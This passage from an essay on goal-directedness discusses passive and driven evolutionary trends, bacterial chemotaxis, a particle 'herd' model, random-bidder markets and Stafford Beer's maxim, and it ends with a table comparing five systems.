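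Gould also warned against looking only at the record holders, a habit that *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes as once pervasive. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the same size and change at random, with no wall to limit their size. The largest will typically be about 32 steps above the starting size after 100 steps, and about 320 above it after 10,000. Someone who followed only the largest would see substantial growth, even though the average had not changed and the smallest lineage had shrunk just as far.

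### Passive and driven trends

In 1994, Daniel McShea, who later helped develop field theory, distinguished passive trends from driven ones, a distinction biologists still use. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that a trend is passive if the forces on different lineages act in different directions, and driven if they act mostly in the same direction. The walk beside the wall is passive. If large animals nearly always had an advantage over small ones, the resulting growth in body size would be driven.

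One test is to track the smallest or simplest members of a group. In a passive trend, the minimum stays near the lower limit while the maximum rises, whereas in a driven trend both tend to rise.

Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. Under either kind of trend, a species near the minimum complexity will probably have more complex descendants, so *Evolutionary Trends* recommends starting from species of intermediate complexity. Among 100 independent ancestor-descendant pairs far from the minimum, a passive trend should produce about 50 increases, and nearly always between 40 and 60, so 70 increases would be good evidence of a driven trend.

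*Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applies this test to a group of photosynthetic bacteria. It counts only cases in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average, as McShea advised, to avoid the influence of the wall. This rule makes increases look slightly more common than they are, because it discards a descendant that falls from just above the average to just below it but never discards an increase from an above-average ancestor.

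Another test looks at smaller groups within the larger one. A wall on the left gives the whole distribution a long tail on the right. If a smaller group far out in that tail has a similar tail, the wall is unlikely to be the cause, and the trend is probably driven. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* applies this test to the numbers of vertebrae in different parts of mammals' backs. On one measure, only about 32 per cent of the skew came from within the smaller groups. Most of the rest came from some groups being more varied than others, which points mainly to a passive trend.

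*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column* examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives and rejected both a random walk and a single long-term drive. The best-fitting models had several optimum values. In these models, a lineage changes at random but tends to return to an optimum, which shifts at certain points in the lineage's history. This tendency to return makes them closer to persistence than either of the simpler models.

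The two results need not conflict, since they concern different measurements and different sets of animals. Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates how a trend can be passive overall but driven within each lineage, if some lineages are driven upwards and others downwards, with a lower limit. The reverse is also possible. A biologist who asks whether a trend in complexity is driven therefore has to specify the group and the period.

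Even a driven trend is only indirect evidence about its cause. In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, Mix separates minimal trends from directed trends. A minimal trend is a real historical change, not an accident of which fossils survived. A directed trend is also larger than random drift would likely produce. This gives some reason to believe that selection was at work, but how strong that reason is depends on the model of drift.

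### Are evolutionary trends goal-directed?

In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) argues that most of the large-scale evolutionary trends biologists have proposed would count as goal-directed to some degree if they turned out to be real. He does not think that any mind guides evolution, or that mammals or human beings were bound to appear. Few of the proposed trends are well documented, apart from the increases in body size and in the number of levels of organisation within organisms.

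McShea's argument applies field theory, which holds that a larger external structure makes a smaller entity persistent and plastic. He takes the structure for an evolving lineage to be its ecology. For example, more than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators. They evolved into flightless birds, which died out when the sea covered the island. After Aldabra re-emerged, the same species from Madagascar settled there and again lost the ability to fly. In McShea's terms, the island guided the birds towards flightlessness roughly as a food gradient guides a bacterium.

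McShea also counts many passive trends as goal-directed, because he thinks a boundary can act as a field. If someone moves a helium balloon ten feet, each atom inside follows its own erratic path but ends up about ten feet further on, because the balloon's skin keeps turning it back. Likewise, if natural selection eliminates birds below a certain size, he considers the resulting rise in average size goal-directed. He excludes trends that arise only from a mathematical limit, such as the fact that an animal cannot have fewer than zero legs, and runs of increases that happen by chance.

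The exception is a problem for the argument because a lineage beside a mathematical wall and one beside a wall made by selection can change in exactly the same way, which makes them equally persistent and plastic. If only one of them has a goal, something other than persistence and plasticity must distinguish them.

A passive trend probably doesn't have much persistence either. Suppose a lineage is 100 steps above the minimum and a famine reduces it to 80. After 100 more steps it will still be at 80 on average, because nothing makes up for the loss. Plasticity is more debatable. After a million steps, lineages that began at the minimum would be 798 steps above it on average, and those that began 100 steps above it would be at about 802, so the starting point hardly matters by then. But the lineages don't all reach the same final state, because the average keeps rising as long as the walk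 continues.

McShea's case is much better for trends that selection drives. Birds less suited to an island leave fewer descendants, so selection tends to correct departures from what suits the island, and it can change direction if predators arrive. The rails are weaker evidence than they seem, because plasticity requires several starting points and the same species arrived both times. Unrelated birds that lost flight on other islands would be better evidence.

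A critic can accept all this and still object that the word "goal" has lost most of its interest. McShea says that his account puts the history of life in the same category as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, though as a far more elaborate case, and that someone could reject field theory for this reason. He mostly prefers to accept the result and measure how goal-directed each trend is. That seems reasonable for driven trends, but for passive ones it is hard to see what would be left to measure once we know where the wall is.

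### How a bacterium finds food

A bacterium swimming towards food takes a random walk that changes with the food. In 1972 the biophysicists Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published three-dimensional tracks of single *E. coli* cells they had followed under a microscope. Lecuit reproduces some of their results in *Cellular Motility*. One cell, in water with no food gradient, made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds.

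Between runs, a cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction. Berg and Brown measured 1,166 of these turns and found small ones more common than large ones. Runs ended at random, so a run that had already lasted two seconds was no more likely to stop in the next instant than one that had just begun.

When Berg and Brown put cells in a gradient of an attractive chemical, the cells tumbled less often than usual while swimming up it. According to *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli*, they did not tumble more often than usual while swimming down. Berg calls the bacterium an "optimist" because it prolongs good runs without cutting bad ones short. The cell may not need a separate way of sensing each direction to do this, since *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space and Time* reproduces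 the asymmetry without one.

The cell compares concentrations over time because it is too small and moves too fast to compare the water at its front with the water at its back. As Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, it compares the concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before, and anything earlier has no effect. If the concentration has risen, the cell's next tumble tends to come later.

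Brown and Berg confirmed this in 1974 by using an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the water, so that its concentration rose everywhere at once. All the runs became longer, whichever way the cells were swimming. The cells responded as if each had found the right direction, although no direction was better than any other.

The cells track certain chemicals rather than food itself. Lecuit's lecture also includes work from 1969 by the biochemist Julius Adler, who found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Ordinary cells ignored glycerol, although they can live on it. The goal of the swimming is a higher concentration of certain chemicals, and its function is presumably to feed the cell. Wright drew the same distinction for plankton.

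The resulting progress is slow. In a simulation Berg reports, 100 cells swam for ten minutes each and drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed. *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms* reports a drift of 2.7 micrometres per second for real cells in a different gradient, and no detectable sideways drift. Delayed tumbling may not fully explain the drift, because *Statistical parameter inference of bacterial swimming strategies* (Seyrich, Alirezaeizanjani and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells swimming up a gradient also turn through smaller angles when they tumble.

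Such a weak bias can produce reliable progress. Suppose a walker steps up a gradient with probability 0.55 and down it with probability 0.45. Her average progress per step is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, with a variance of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. After 1,000 independent steps, she will be 100 steps up on average, with a standard deviation of √990, or about 31. Her chance of being below where she started falls from about one in four after ten steps to less than one in a thousand after 1,000.

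Judging evolutionary trends by the minimum can mislead. If 1,000 lineages all had this upward bias, after 1,000 steps the average would have risen by 100 steps, but the lowest lineage would typically be about where it began. The trend would be driven, but it would look passive by that test until the minimum clearly rose.

A probability of 0.55 does not make the walker goal-directed. A drunkard on a slightly sloping street might have the same bias, and we could predict his progress equally well. If someone moves the food to the other end, the drunkard carries on down the street, but a bacterium starts to favour the opposite direction within about four seconds because it compares past and present concentrations of food.

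They also differ in whether a change inside the individual can remove the trend but leave its movement intact. In 1967 Adler, John Armstrong and Margaret Dahl described 40 mutants of *E. coli* that swam well but did not gather around any of the chemicals tested. The mutants had lost something that connects what a cell senses to how it swims. The woman beside the wall could not lose her trend in this way, because no part of her produces it.

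### Particles that seem to follow their food

A crowd can follow moving food even if none of its members responds to the food's position. *How do life, economy and other complex systems escape the heat death?* (Solomon and Golo, 2014) describes a model with two kinds of particle, A and B, that move at random on a grid. A particles never die or multiply. B particles die at a steady rate and multiply only when they share a square with an A particle, so the A particles are in effect their food.

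In one example, a row of 14 squares contains a single A, which is food for the Bs. The B population grows at a rate of 0.68 per unit of time on the square with the A and shrinks at a rate of 0.2 on every other square. If we calculate as though the food were spread evenly over all the squares, the growth rate is −0.14 and the Bs should die out.

But the food is not evenly spread. Suppose each square starts with 100 Bs and nothing moves for five units of time. The square with the A will then have about 3,000 Bs, and the other 13 will have fewer than 500 in total. The even-spread calculation predicts only about 700 Bs across all the squares.

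When the particles can move again, some Bs are always wandering into the neighbouring squares, so when the A hops to one of these, a few Bs are already there and start to multiply. Those left behind die off. An observer who saw only the density of Bs would see what looks like a herd pursuing its food, even though each B is no more likely to step towards the A than away from it.

Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues found in *The importance of being discrete* that the Bs always survive in this way on a large enough surface, even if the average growth rate is negative. Solomon and Golo report that, with one set of values, the Bs die out on a grid of 30 by 30 squares but flourish on one of 100 by 100.

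The model explains why Berg and Brown's tracking of single cells was important. Bacteria could have clustered around food because the cells there multiplied faster or lived longer. The tracks showed that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because each cell's runs depended on the gradient.

Solomon and Golo attribute the ability to sense and follow food to the herd, not to the particles. The herd does follow food, and it would recover from being scattered if a few Bs remained near an A. It is harder to justify saying that the herd senses food, because the Bs multiply where the food is and no part of the herd registers that it is in the wrong place. The herd changes position through births and deaths, so it resembles a lineage under natural selection more than a bacterium. Anyone who accepts McShea's argument about driven trends therefore has a good reason to call the herd goal-directed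 too, though its members are not.

### A market of random bidders

The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a similar test on markets in 1993, replacing the traders with computer programs that made random offers. The programs did not remember, learn, or try to make a profit. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price.

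Gode and Sunder compared two kinds of trading program. Constrained buyers bid at random between zero and what the goods were worth to them, and constrained sellers asked for a random price between their cost and an upper limit. Unconstrained programs could also make offers that would lose them money. The constrained programs achieved close to 100 per cent of the largest possible combined gain, about as much as human traders do, while the unconstrained ones achieved much less.

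Suppose, for example, that a sack of wheat is worth $10 to one buyer and $5 to another, and costs one seller $3 to supply and another $8. The largest possible combined gain is $7, which the traders get if the $10 buyer deals with the $3 seller and the other two stay out. If all four trade, the combined gain is $4, or 57 per cent of the maximum, whoever deals with whom.

Unconstrained programs that continue until everyone has traded always reach 57 per cent efficiency. Constrained programs cannot make the losing trade between the $5 buyer and the $8 seller, so once the other two have traded with each other, trading stops at the maximum. If random pairs make offers and no seller asks for more than $12, those two trade with each other about three times in four, which gives an average efficiency of 89 per cent. No program searches for the best result, and the high efficiency comes mostly from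 the rule against losses.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, make two criticisms of the experiment. The first concerns the rule against trading at a loss, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as part of the market. But a real buyer may well have more money than the goods are worth to her, and the market's organisers cannot know what they are worth to her. If she never overpays, it is by choice. On this view the programs acted with some purpose, because each one refused every trade that would leave it worse off.

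Gjerstad and Shachat's second criticism is that prices did not settle. In simulations of the constrained programs, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders and 1.74 among programs that learned from earlier offers. They ask whether anyone would say that a wheat price had converged if successive buyers paid $624, $371 and $736, and the last buyer of the day happened to pay about the right amount.

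The example of four traders shows how a market can be efficient without a settled price. Supply equals demand at any price between $5 and $8, but the buyer willing to pay $10 and the seller willing to accept $3 share a gain of $7 whether they agree on $3.50 or $9.50, and the price only determines how they split it.

Economists call this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation because it shows how people can produce a result that looks planned without aiming at it. The experiment strengthens such explanations of efficiency, since the traders need hardly any aims. It also makes efficiency poor evidence that the market as a whole has a purpose, because if random bidders who avoid losses do nearly as well as people, a purpose is hardly needed to explain the result.

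A steady price is different, because people produce one and the random programs do not. Programs that learn can also produce one, though each learns only how to get a better deal for itself. So when the price in the wheat market settles where supply meets demand, that is good evidence that traders adapt, but still not much evidence that the market has a goal of its own.

### Is a system's purpose what it does?

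Someone might argue that if a market reliably produces gains, then producing gains is its purpose, whatever goes on inside it. The British management consultant Stafford Beer expressed this view in the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

This is often sensible advice for managers. A company may say that it values safety, but its accident record is better evidence of how it operates. One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car kept developing new faults while he waited. He suggested that the company might see this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in parts, while he saw it as a system for not supplying them. Beer accepted that such conclusions can be absurd, and that it is the observer who attributes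 the purpose.

Taken literally, the maxim implies that no system can fail at its purpose. The writer Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that a hospital which cures two-thirds of its cancer patients would have the purpose of curing only two-thirds of them. Likewise, the cat at the empty mouse hole would have the purpose of crouching there. The maxim also doesn't identify which of a system's many effects is its purpose. For example, a bacterium warms the water slightly as it swims, and it does this more reliably than it finds food.

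We can often learn more by changing what the system does and seeing how it responds. If a new manager stocked more parts and the company cut the stock back again, that would suggest it was trying to save money. If the company welcomed the extra stock and kept it, the delays were probably just a fault. Under Beer's maxim, the two companies look the same until someone intervenes.

### Five systems compared

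The table applies this kind of test to five systems. The supposed goal of the walled walk is to get away from the wall, and that of the random market is to reach the largest combined gain. "Error" means a departure from the supposed goal, and a system is sensitive to error if some part of the system responds in a way that tends to reduce the departure.

A gas spreading through a room shows both plasticity and persistence, which are signs of goal-directedness, and it fills the new space if someone moves a wall. But each molecule moves in the same way whether or not the gas is evenly spread, so no part of the gas responds to progress toward an even spread. A bacterium does have a part that responds to its progress, although that part detects improvement, whereas a thermostat detects distance from a fixed target.

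| | Reaches the end from many starts? | Recovers from a push? | Follows a moved target? | Contains something sensitive to error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a closed room | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a wall moves | No |
| Random walk beside a wall | No, it has no final position | No, except at the wall | No, though a moving wall pushes walkers it touches | No |
| Market of random bidders | Nearly | Not within a trading period, since bad trades stand | Yes, if values or costs change | Only to a trader's own losses, not to the market's |
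| Bacterium in a food gradient | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Yes, after a few seconds | Yes, to whether the concentration is rising |
| Thermostat with its heater | Yes, if the room starts too cold | Yes, after a loss of heat | Yes, if someone turns the dial up | Yes, to the gap between actual and chosen temperature |
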